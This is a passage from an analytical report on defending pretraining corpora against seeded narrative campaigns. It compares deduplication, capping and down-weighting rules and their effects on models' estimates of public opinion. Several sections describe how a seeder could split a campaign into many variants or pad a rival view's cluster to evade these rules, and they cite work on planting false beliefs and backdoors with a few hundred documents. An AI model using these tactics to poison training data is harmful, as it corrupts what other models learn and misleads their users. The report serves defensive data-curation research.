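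| Clusters the test flags | 950 | 49,950 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flagged clusters, or about 2%, are manufactured. For half of the flagged clusters to be manufactured, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 genuine clusters.

The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if there were ten times as many manufactured clusters, only 16% of the clusters the test flagged would be manufactured.

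Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured the same effect in a smaller case. They planted ten campaign channels that each posted one reworded rumour a day. Their best detector ranked a campaign channel above an ordinary one 94% of the time, yet on average only one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Campaign channels made up about 5% of the total, fifty times the share in the example above.

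Combining tests helps if their errors are independent. Alarms would then be right 27% of the time if two such tests had to agree, and 87% if three did. In practice the errors overlap. A news agency story has tightly packed embeddings, shared details and simultaneous publication, so it would set off all three tests for the same innocent reason.

Proving that a test is good enough is also difficult. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one genuine cluster in 10,000, its developer would have to run it on about 30,000 clusters known to be genuine and get no false alarms. Establishing the origin of even one cluster can be hard. The air-quality regulator could not settle where one set of emails came from, even though it had the senders' addresses.

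Human review is feasible but slow. At ten minutes each, 50,900 clusters would take one person nearly five years of full-time work, and ten minutes is rarely enough to trace who owns the sites. Reviewers do better when they start with a short list, such as clusters whose sites also share other obscure stories.

### Should curators judge intent at all?

One reason to judge intent is that a model is supposed to learn the widespread worry about jobs but not the complaints about Orvane that one firm invented. Treating both clusters alike gets at least one of them wrong. Outside evidence sometimes settles whether a cluster is manufactured. Registration records connected the Metric Media sites, and the Pravda network openly republishes state media. A curator who acts on such evidence can rely on documented control instead of guessing motives from prose.

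The opposing view is that curators should treat every large cluster the same way, whatever its origin. American rulemaking offers a precedent. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments in federal jobs, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law emphasises the substance of the distinct arguments and does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. An official who follows this rule can answer an argument once without having to find out whether 100,000 letters were genuine.

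Equal treatment also avoids a political risk. A company that decides which opinions are authentic will make mistakes, and those mistakes may affect some groups more than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their detector to catch 80% of a quiet campaign's channels, it also flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones, though the groups were small. In another test, a detector based on shared wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels, so which community a curator accuses can depend on the method used.

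The rulemaking analogy has a limit, though. An agency wants arguments, so it loses little by reading each one once. A language model might also need a rough measure of public support or opposition, which Marcum and Paine say the totals can provide. A rule based on cluster size also affects popular views most, so it isn't neutral between common and rare opinions.

Metales and colleagues found that ignoring repetition can also make a model accept fewer true claims. They asked two small language models to judge claims from news reports, first with all the reports and then with only one from each group of detected copies. When the copies were reworded, Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell from 62% to 9%, but its acceptance of true claims also fell, from 34% to 24%. For phi4, acceptance of true claims fell by only about two percentage points. Neither model was trained on the reports, so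 the size of the effect may be different for models that are.

Because so few clusters are manufactured, judging intent from text alone across a whole corpus is hard to defend. Judging it for particular networks, using ownership records or other outside evidence, is much easier to defend. A builder can judge those networks separately and apply one rule to all the remaining clusters. That rule should probably be mild, whether it deletes, caps or down-weights pages, because in the example above 999 of every 1,000 clusters it affects are genuine.

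## Deleting, capping or down-weighting a cluster

A rule that applies to every large cluster mostly affects genuine opinion, so a builder needs to know how it changes the balance between views as well as how much seeded text it removes. Keeping one copy leaves a single document from a cluster of *n*. A cap of *K* leaves *n* or *K* documents, whichever is smaller. Down-weighting samples each page with probability *n*^(*a*−1), where *a* is between 0 and 1, and so leaves *n*^*a* documents on average. It changes nothing when *a* is 1 and leaves an average of one document when *a* is 0.

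### Three views on one question

Suppose a seeder has published 10,000 pages for one side of a disputed question. A million people have each written a page for a rival view, and 100 people have written in favour of a third. If each view forms one cluster, the rules give:

| Rule | Seeded pages | Genuine pages | Rare pages | Seeded share | Genuine share | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
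| No change | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |
| Keep one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Cap of 500 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| Square root (*a* = 0.5) | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 9% | 90% | 0.9% |

Every rule cuts the seeder's dose by at least 95% but raises the seeder's share at least ninefold. The share rises because the rules remove a larger fraction of a larger cluster. If one view has *r* times as many pages as another, down-weighting changes the ratio to *r*^*a*, so 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1 under the square root. A cap makes any two clusters above the limit equal in size. It gives the seeder the largest share in the table because the seeded pages fill the cap and the rare ones don't.

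The dose falls only if the developer fills the freed space with text on other subjects. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the *n*^*a* rule to captioned images and rescales the results to a fixed total, repeating items from small clusters where necessary. If a developer did this with only the three views above and kept the total at 1,010,100 pages, the square-root rule would give the seeder 91,000 pages, showing each original page about nine times. In a full corpus, the freed space is spread over millions of clusters, but those below a certain size still gain copies, and a small campaign's cluster could be among them.

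### Whether the dose or the share matters

On an obscure subject, where almost nobody contradicts the seeder, the number of documents probably matters more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. By those figures, keeping one document per cluster would prevent most of the effect, but a cap of 500 would be nearly useless. Fine-tuning on a small set of documents is much more concentrated than pretraining, so the same counts may have less effect in a large corpus. However, 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor in pretraining.

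The effect of showing a model a claim less often may not be smooth either. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in what models learn as the mixing ratio varies, and a threshold frequency that depends on model size. Halving a claim's frequency could therefore have no effect, or it could stop the model from learning the claim at all.

When claims compete, their relative frequency in the training data matters. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with both right and wrong solutions. In the main experiments, when all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule and were as common as the right ones, models showed no preference for the right ones. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions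 were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false.

Random errors had less effect. When right and wrong solutions were equally frequent, an 86-million-parameter model gave the right solution 59% of the probability and all wrong solutions combined 41%. A seeded narrative is more like a consistent false rule than like random errors, because its pages all support one conclusion. But mathematics with a single false rule differs greatly from politics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production models.

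Churina and colleagues found that falsehoods about ordinary facts had little effect when they made up a tenth of the texts and far more when they made up half. The square-root rule leaves the seeder with one page for every ten genuine ones, which is close to the first case. The cap leaves the two sides even, as in the second. All three rules may therefore help the seeder on a contested question, although keeping a single page from each side might leave too little text for the model to learn either view.

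The number of documents still has some effect when views compete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examines questions on which two verified accounts conflict, using a web corpus to estimate how often models had encountered each account. An increase of one standard deviation in documents for the less common account was associated with a 15-point rise in answers that included both. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a model needs a certain amount of text about a minority account before it mentions that account at all.

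Clusters with the same number of pages may not influence a model equally. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao et al., 2024) found that when facts conflict, models favour formal text with few spelling errors. A seeder's polished articles may therefore outweigh the same number of forum posts.

A builder who knows which clusters answer the same question can reduce the dose without changing the shares by sampling every cluster at the same rate. Keeping 1% of all three views leaves 100 seeded pages, 10,000 genuine ones and 1 rare one. The seeded dose is the same as under the square root, but its share stays at 1%. The rare view needs a minimum to survive, such as a rule that never reduces a cluster below 100 pages. That rule wouldn't help the seeder here, because 100 seeded pages already remain. Nobody appears to have tested this method on seeded text. It is practical only for a limited list of questions,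 because finding the rival clusters requires the stance and claim tests from earlier sections.

### What a seeder gains by splitting the story

A seeder who expects one of these rules can write versions different enough to fall into separate clusters. If *n* pages form *m* equal clusters, each has *n*/*m* pages and a weight of (*n*/*m*)^*a*. The total is:

*m* × (*n*/*m*)^*a* = *m*^(1−*a*) × *n*^*a*

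Splitting therefore multiplies the campaign's weight by *m*^(1−*a*). Keeping one copy is the case where *a* is 0, so the gain is the full factor of *m*. Under a cap the total is *n* or *mK*, whichever is smaller. For 10,000 seeded pages:

| Rule | 1 cluster | 20 clusters | 100 clusters | 10,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one | 1 | 20 | 100 | 10,000 |
| *a* = 0.2 | 6 | 69 | 251 | 10,000 |
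| *a* = 0.5 | 100 | 447 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| *a* = 0.8 | 1,585 | 2,885 | 3,981 | 10,000 |
| Cap of 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With twenty versions, the cap has no effect. The power rules lose their effect more slowly, and when *a* is near 1, adding versions gains little because the rule removes little to begin with.

Under the square-root rule, a seeder's hundred clusters of a hundred pages have a total weight of 1,000, the same as a million genuine pages in a single cluster. Genuine pages would rarely form a single cluster, though. If they also divide into clusters of a hundred, the seeder's share falls back to 1%, because a page's weight depends only on the size of its own cluster. The rule therefore raises the seeder's share only if its pages are more varied for their number than the genuine ones. They may well be, since people who hold a common opinion often repeat a few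 familiar arguments, while a seeder can produce as much variety as the rule requires.

Writing the extra versions costs almost nothing. At the $1 per million output tokens assumed earlier, 10,000 pages of 1,000 tokens cost $10, however many versions they contain. How much the seeder has to change the text depends on how the builder forms the clusters. Rewording is enough to split a cluster based on MinHash. To split one based on page embeddings, the seeder has to vary the genre or the framing. The seeder already has a reason to vary the genre, because Lee and colleagues found that models learn better from retellings in new genres.

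Claim matching makes splitting harder, because the seeder has to change the accusation itself. One version could say that Orvane passes messages to insurers, another to employers and another to banks. If the seeder divides 10,000 pages among a hundred such claims, each claim has 100 pages, which the square root reduces to the weight of ten. The model might not learn any single accusation well, but it could still pick up a general distrust of Orvane, which may be all the seeder wants. A builder can weight all claims of betrayal by Orvane as one cluster, but that would also down-weight unrelated, genuine complaints.

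A seeder can also pad an opponent's cluster. Suppose 400 people have written rebuttals and the cluster is capped at 500 pages. If the seeder adds 9,600 weak rebuttals that match them, a random selection of 500 will include only about 20 of the originals. The rebuttal stays in the corpus, but mostly in the seeder's words. Choosing the best-written pages instead would help only if the seeder's pages were worse written.

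### Reweighting research and what it measured

*SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes down-weighting pages instead of deleting them. The method scores each page individually rather than forming clusters. It trains a simple model to predict each token from the three before it, then uses the average predicted probability of a page's tokens as the page's "commonness". It sorts pages by commonness into groups, for example 20, and samples the most common group up to ten times less often than the least common.

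They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of web text. A model trained with the new weights matched the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts test text) of one trained without them in at least 26% fewer steps. Average accuracy on 12 tasks rose from 36.8% to 38.6%, compared with 37.4% when MinHash was used to remove duplicates instead. The weights also helped on two corpora that had already been strictly deduplicated.

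Commonness is only loosely related to how many pages tell the same story. Fluent Orvane pages written by a chatbot would probably score as common, but so would a plainly written denial or a page of gardening advice. A seeder could raise a page's weight by using unusual words. Even if the method put every seeded page in the most common group, it would sample them a tenth as often as the rarest text, so a campaign of 10,000 pages would keep far more weight than under square-root weighting.

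Other methods do use clusters. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering*, balanced common and rare text and did better than random sampling. The most direct test of the *n*^*a* rule comes from Liang and colleagues' work on images, where clusters represent subjects such as tennis or the sea. They trained models with seven values of *a* and measured accuracy on a standard image test and on a set of rare subjects:

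| *a* | Standard test | Rare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal clusters) | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.4 | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 36.4% | 15.6% |
| 1 (random sampling) | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 5.1% |

If the best value for images carried over to text, the seeder in the three-view example would have a 26% share. A small *a* helps both rare subjects and the seeder because it gives small clusters more weight whatever they contain. Liang and colleagues also describe an earlier image dataset, MetaCLIP, whose developers capped each category at 20,000 examples. They argue that completely flattening the distribution goes too far, and the small drop from *a* = 0.2 to *a* = 0 gives this argument some support.

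A newer rule for text keeps fewer copies of a passage once it becomes very common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, count identical lines and sentences across a corpus. For a short passage with *C* copies, they keep roughly *C*(1 − 1/*N*)^(*C*−1), and always at least one. With *N* at 33.3, as in their final version, the number kept peaks at about 12 when the corpus has 33 copies and falls to one above about 170 copies. They keep fewer copies of longer passages, and only one of any passage over 512 characters.

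They designed it this way because the most repeated passages they inspected were mostly menus, licences and advertisements, while passages with a few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. Models trained on the result averaged 52.9 on eight tests, compared with 52.1 when the same system kept one copy of everything and 51.5 with only document-level MinHash. The system replaces numbers with a placeholder before matching, so it would still catch a copied sentence in which a seeder had changed a 37% premium increase to 41%, but it would miss any real rewording. This rule would be perverse for clusters of opinions, because a view with 33 supporters would get 12 pages and a view with a million would get one.

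These studies all measured loss (prediction error) or benchmark scores. None planted a narrative and tested whether the weighting weakened it, so their gains are evidence about general quality and don't show which rule resists a planted narrative.

### When developers treat repetition as quality

Some developers do the reverse and give repeated pages more weight. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on several samples of the same size from a filtered web corpus. A uniform sample scored 44.4 on a set of 22 tasks. Removing duplicates before sampling lowered the score to 41.7, because pages with many copies tended to be better and were no longer more likely to be sampled. A sample drawn only from pages with at least seven duplicates, with one copy of each, scored 45.8.

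However, a sample that preserved the groups of copies scored only 34.1. Duplicate counts were useful for choosing pages, but training on the copies did harm. The best result, 46.1, came from ranking each page by the worse of its duplicate count and its quality-classifier score, then keeping one copy of each top page. A seeder's page would have to do well on both measures, and a fluent page with a few copies might.

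*TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) is a corpus that records how many copies each page had across 99 crawls. Its recipe for repeating pages turns about 5 trillion tokens into more than 15 trillion. According to *FineWeb2*, the recipe includes a page three times if it had 2 to 5 copies, five times if it had 6 to 100, eight times if it had 101 to 1,000, and ten times if it had more than 1,000.

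*FineWeb2* criticises those weights for favouring the most copied pages, which it found were generally worse. It instead bases weights on the share of pages its quality filters removed at each cluster size. In most languages checked, this share was highest for pages with no copies and for pages with very many. *FineWeb2* repeats pages ten times at the cluster size with the lowest removal rate, once at sizes with above-average rates, and between one and ten times at the rest. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) raises the weight in proportion to cluster size but caps it for very large clusters, which it regards as signs of spam or boilerplate.

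There is good evidence that very large clusters of copies are usually junk. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a model trained partly on TxT360, finds that clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contain templates such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. *CMASS* (2026) finds that the largest groups of exact duplicates in another corpus are mostly website boilerplate and the output of failed text extraction.

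These recipes could amplify a campaign even if the seeder never publishes the same text twice. They compare pages across many crawls, so a page collects duplicates of itself just by staying online. Suppose a seeder publishes 1,000 reworded Orvane pages and each turns up in six crawls. MinHash reduces each set of six to one page, and the TxT360 recipe then includes that page five times, so the campaign enters training as 5,000 pages. Under *FineWeb2*'s rule it could be as many as 10,000, if six happened to be the most heavily weighted cluster size.

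The TxT360 data includes a partial remedy. It stores both the number of copies and the number of crawls in which they appeared. One example page has 166 copies from 57 crawls. A builder can use these counts to distinguish a page that stayed online from one that many sites copied. Neither count measures how many people chose to make the claim.

The same weights would have a very different effect on clusters of reworded pages. In the three-view example, the seeded and genuine clusters would each keep one page and repeat it ten times, and the rare cluster would repeat its page five times. The shares would be 40%, 40% and 20%, close to the equal shares produced by keeping one page per cluster. So the seeder benefits from the combination of a detector that misses rewording and a rule that gives more weight to repeated pages.

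Alrashed and Orabona keep only pages that at least two corpora contain, which favors a different kind of repetition, across corpora. The argument for this rule depends on the corpora's builders making different mistakes, as independent human annotators might. But the corpora are filtered versions of a shared pool of web pages, so one posting can count as agreement between several of them. Alrashed and Orabona record how many corpora contain each page, so a builder could require three or more, but that would help little against an error that every filter shares.

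### A procedure for choosing the rule

No single rule suits every cluster, but the table gives a sensible starting point. The first matching row from the top applies. The numbers are judgements, since no study has tested them against a real campaign.

| What the builder has found | What to do |
|---|---|
| Near-identical copies, on any subject | Keep one and record how many there were |
| Many doubtful matches in a checked sample | Change nothing until the matching improves |
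| Ownership records or other outside evidence that one group controls the sites | Keep one page per claim from that group, and leave other authors alone |
| Fewer than about 30 reworded pages | Leave them, except in a small language |
| Reworded pages on an obscure subject that few others cover | Cap the claim at about ten pages and keep every denial |
| Rival views on a contested question | Sample all sides at the same rate, with a minimum for rare views |
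| A large cluster with no organised disagreement, such as travel tips | Use the square root, or a higher *a* |

The cap for obscure subjects is low because the belief rate in the Qwen3 experiment had nearly levelled off by 100 documents. But if a thousand customers really did catch Orvane selling their messages, the cap would leave only ten of their accounts in the training data. A person should review these clusters before the cap applies, starting with health, elections and accusations against named people or companies, where a mistake in either direction does the most harm.

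The weights can also include matching confidence directly. If *c* is the probability that a page belongs to its cluster, its expected weight is 1 − *c* + *c* × *n*^(*a*−1). In a cluster of 1,000 pages with *a* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.7, each page keeps a weight of 0.32, instead of 0.03 if the match were certain. A page placed there by mistake therefore loses much less weight. But if all the pages really are copies, the seeder keeps the equivalent of 322 pages instead of 32, so better matching is worthwhile for the largest clusters.

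*Olmo 3* ran a second MinHash pass on groups of 500 or more documents, using 200 bands of 31 numbers, which moves the steep part of the matching curve from a similarity of about 0.74 to about 0.84. In smaller groups, it compared every pair. A builder of a narrative detector could similarly run more language-model checks on a cluster as it grows, because a page wrongly matched to a large cluster loses more of its weight.

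Storing the weights separately from the text is also wise. Vinagre and colleagues let users keep all duplicate documents and label each with its cluster's ID and size. A developer who later learns that a cluster was genuine, or had one owner, can then change its weight before the next training run without searching the corpus again.

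## What a model loses when common views are down-weighted

If a million people each write a page supporting the same view, the square-root rule keeps about a thousand of those pages. What the model loses depends on what it would have learned from the rest. It might have learned from the repetition that the view is true, that many people hold it, or how people argue for it. Flattening, meaning any rule that shrinks large clusters more than small ones, affects each of these differently.

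### Truth, prevalence and argument

"AI will cost many people their jobs" is a prediction, so its appearance on many pages is weak evidence that it is true. If a model treats repetition as evidence, down-weighting the claim makes the model less confident in it, which is probably an improvement.

Down-weighting common views also down-weights well-established facts, and models recall a fact better the more often it appears. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the chance of a correct answer rose roughly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. If that held at every frequency, reducing the number of pages that state a fact from a million to a thousand would reduce recall as much as reducing it from a thousand to one. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on scholarly references and found that recall levels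 off at high frequencies, so the best-known facts may lose little.

A model can use more than frequency to judge what is true. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model favoured right answers over equally common random errors, but models of 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. Larger models may therefore depend less on how often a claim appears, at least when the errors differ from one another.

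Prevalence, the share of people who hold a view, is easier to distort. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), 71% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey said AI will lead to fewer jobs. Suppose the other 29% all disagree, everyone writes one page, and each side forms one cluster. Weighting each cluster by the square root of its size turns the 71:29 split into 61:39, and keeping one page per cluster makes it 50:50. A model that judged opinion by the balance of pages would understate the majority by 10 percentage points in the first case and 21 in the second.

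Down-weighting can also remove rare arguments within a common view. Suppose one in every thousand of the million jobs pages describes a court interpreter who lost work to translation software. If the pages are randomly sampled down to a thousand, on average one such page is left, and there is a 37% chance that none is. A builder can avoid this by choosing pages that give different reasons. The model would then be trained on most of the arguments, but the sample would poorly reflect which ones people use most.

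### Evidence that models absorb the balance of opinion

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, trained BERT, an early language model, on a week of COVID-19 coverage from one news outlet at a time. They compared the model's probabilities for words such as "necessary" with the survey answers of people who named that outlet as their main news source. The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training. But those people had probably followed the same coverage, which may have shaped their answers, and a web corpus has no matching audience of this kind.

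Later studies compared models with their own training data. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used survey questions about 32 US Supreme Court cases. The leanings of two models trained on the open corpus Dolma correlated with Dolma's at 0.57 and 0.63, while most of the eight models tested showed no significant correlation with public opinion. With only 32 cases, a correlation below about 0.35 would not be significant, so the test could have missed a modest correlation with public opinion.

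Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those of models on eight policy issues. Most base models already showed this correlation, so later tuning doesn't explain it.

Both studies measured which side a model takes, not its estimate of how many people take that side. A model could favour the majority view in its own answers and still badly misjudge how many people hold it.

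Tuning can also distort the balance of views a model expresses, whatever the corpus contains. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) tested models on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. One model tuned on human feedback mostly expressed the dominant view of certain groups, and its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

### How well models estimate opinion

Models match survey results much more closely when asked for percentages than when asked to play individual respondents. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods using GPT-4o mini and found that asking for percentages was more accurate in 77% of 1,680 cases (84 policy questions for each of 20 demographic groups). The role-played answers varied far less than real people's. *When Synthetic Users Fail*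 (2026) reports the same advantage on two large surveys, and on one of them the percentages nearly matched the human results.

The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that "digital twins", or simulated respondents, estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins made some answers look nearly universal. Down-weighting common views in the corpus might not fix this, since Gong and colleagues restored much of the variation in their test by changing only the prompt.

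Accuracy also depends on the question. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that AI estimates came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

This pattern suggests that models learn how common a view is partly from reports of polls. Flattening would affect those reports differently from the number of pages expressing each view. A news story about a poll might have 500 copies, and keeping only one could leave too little text for the model to learn the figure. But people also write more about the subjects that pollsters ask about most, so the pattern doesn't rule out that models learn from the balance of pages.

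### Do page counts measure opinion?

Page counts don't reliably measure opinion, because people on each side don't write equally often. A columnist can publish hundreds of pages on AI and jobs while most of the 71% publish none. Syndication multiplies the columnist's pages, and automation can produce even more. The Pravda network alone publishes about 6.6 million articles a year, which is more than a million people would produce if they wrote six pages each.

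People may also keep quiet about a view because they wrongly believe that few others share it. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) cites a worldwide survey in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to address climate change. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% were. A model trained on what people write about "most people" could learn to reproduce this underestimate accurately.

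Political text gives a rough idea of the mismatch. In the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues sampled, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 49% of American adults were Democrats or leaned that way, and 46% were Republicans or leaned that way. The square-root rule would cut the ratio in the text to between 1.3 and 1.6 if the left's clusters are larger, but would barely change it if the left has more clusters of similar size. The comparison is loose because English text comes from many countries and the author of a left-leaning page may not be a Democrat.

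Flattening can therefore bring a corpus closer to survey results, depending on how far the page count was off. For the jobs question, with 71% as the target and each side in one cluster:

| Pages that make the claim | After the square root | After keeping one per side | Closest to 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 50% | Keep one |
| 55% | 53% | 50% | No change |
| 71% | 61% | 50% | No change |
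| 85% | 70% | 50% | Square root |
| 95% | 81% | 50% | Square root |

The square root brings the split closer to 71% only if the claim appears on fewer than half of the pages or on more than about 77% of them. If the majority view on the web differs from the real one, as in the first row, flattening can make the split even but can't restore the real majority. A builder can find the right amount of flattening only for questions a survey has already answered, and giving the model the survey results would be simpler in those cases.

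### An experiment nobody appears to have run

The deduplication studies that He and colleagues review judge the results by model performance. None of the studies covered here trained models on semantically deduplicated text and then measured their estimates of public opinion, and there appears to be no such experiment. It could work like this:

1. Choose 200 questions with recent national survey results, including many that pollsters rarely ask. Add 50 invented questions, such as whether a fictional town should close its tramline, and write pages for each side in known proportions.
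2. Group the corpus by claim and make three versions: one unchanged, one with square-root weights and one that keeps a single page per claim. Fill the freed space with text on unrelated subjects so that all three are the same length.
3. Train matched models of 0.4, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each version, with three random starts. Several sizes are necessary because Kazdan and colleagues found that differently worded texts act more like duplicates in more capable models.
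4. Test each model before and after the same tuning. Measure whether it accepts the claim, what percentage of people it estimates would agree, and how many distinct arguments it produces for each side.

At 20 training tokens per parameter and the $2 per GPU hour assumed earlier, the 27 runs would cost about $250,000, nearly all of it for the largest models. If a rule's effect varies by about 10 points between questions, its average over 200 questions would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

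The experiment should record both the distribution a model states and its answer probabilities, because *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines cases in which the two disagree. It should also use several prompt phrasings, since Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, found severe sensitivity to prompt wording across 18 models. The models should answer without written reasoning, because *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that such reasoning narrows the range of answers.

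The invented questions test whether models learn from page counts, because no poll about the tramline exists. If 70% of the planted pages favour closing it and models trained on the unchanged corpus estimate support at close to 70%, flattening will remove information that models use to judge how common a view is. Repeating the 1.5-billion-parameter runs without any pages that report polls would add only about $11,000. If those models do much worse on the real questions, then models rely on the poll reports, and a builder should protect those pages before the opinion pages.

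### Ways to preserve prevalence

Each of the remedies below can fail both majorities and minorities.

| Remedy | How a majority view can lose | How a minority view can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Record the cluster's size on each kept page | Its supporters write little, so the number is small | The label marks it as rare, even where it is common locally |
| Add documents that state survey results | No pollster has asked about it | The survey combines it with other answers |
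| Exempt opinions from flattening | More prolific opponents still outnumber it | It keeps its tiny share of the text |
| Look up prevalence when answering | The model ignores the result and repeats what it memorised | The search finds only national figures |

A size label could be a line of text such as "one of about 1,000,000 similar pages". Nobody seems to have tested whether models learn how common a view is from such labels. The label would also help a seeder, because after square-root weighting, 100 of the 10,000 Orvane pages would remain, each with a label saying that 10,000 pages agree. Counting separately owned sites would be safer, and the builder could keep the number in a database, outside the training text, until there is evidence that labels work.

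Training on documents that state survey results is the most promising remedy where good surveys exist. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) supports this indirectly, reporting that calibrating Llama 3 70B's answers on two survey datasets raised its agreement with a third dataset from 73.1 to 84.6. But that method corrected the model's output, and training on survey documents might work less well.

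Each document should include the exact question, the date and the population. The 71% figure is about jobs in general. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, found that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. A model that confused the two questions would be wrong by 44 points. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a survey of over 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy but not employment. "AI is good for the economy" and "AI is good for workers" therefore need separate documents.

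Survey answers to related questions can mislead too. In the Pew survey from February 2026, 71% of adults said AI will make their personal information less secure. That doesn't mean they believe the accusation against Orvane, which no survey has asked about.

Exempting opinions from down-weighting keeps their raw counts, including the copies a seeder planted. The builder also has to decide what counts as an opinion. Ceron and colleagues measured how well two annotators agreed on whether documents supported, opposed or were neutral toward eight policies. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.48 on financial policy to 0.89 on the environment. A seeder could exploit the exemption by rewriting the claim "Orvane passes messages to insurers" as the opinion "I don't trust Orvane with anything I wouldn't tell my insurer".

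Looking up a survey at answer time keeps the figure current, but models don't always use what they find. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared nine model setups with polls from the 2024 US election. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, typically by 10 to 15 points, and those with internet access were not consistently more accurate. The models had to forecast exit polls without being pointed to a particular survey, so a system that retrieves the right poll might do better.

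Giving a model a correct figure can also make its estimate worse. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict how many people in each country believed that others would pay for climate action. Telling the models what share of people were themselves willing to pay cut the average error from 7.6 to 5.4 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 8.1 to 5.4 for Llama 4 Maverick. It raised the error from 9.0 to 13.8 for GPT-4o mini and from 13.0 to 14.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave the new figure too much weight.

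Down-weighting common views might make look-up work better. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) finds that the more often a subject appears in training text, the more likely models are to repeat a memorised answer instead of using one in the prompt. A model trained on fewer pages about AI and jobs may therefore be more likely to use a new poll. It may be just as likely to use a fake one, so the look-up should use a fixed list of pollsters instead of an open web search.
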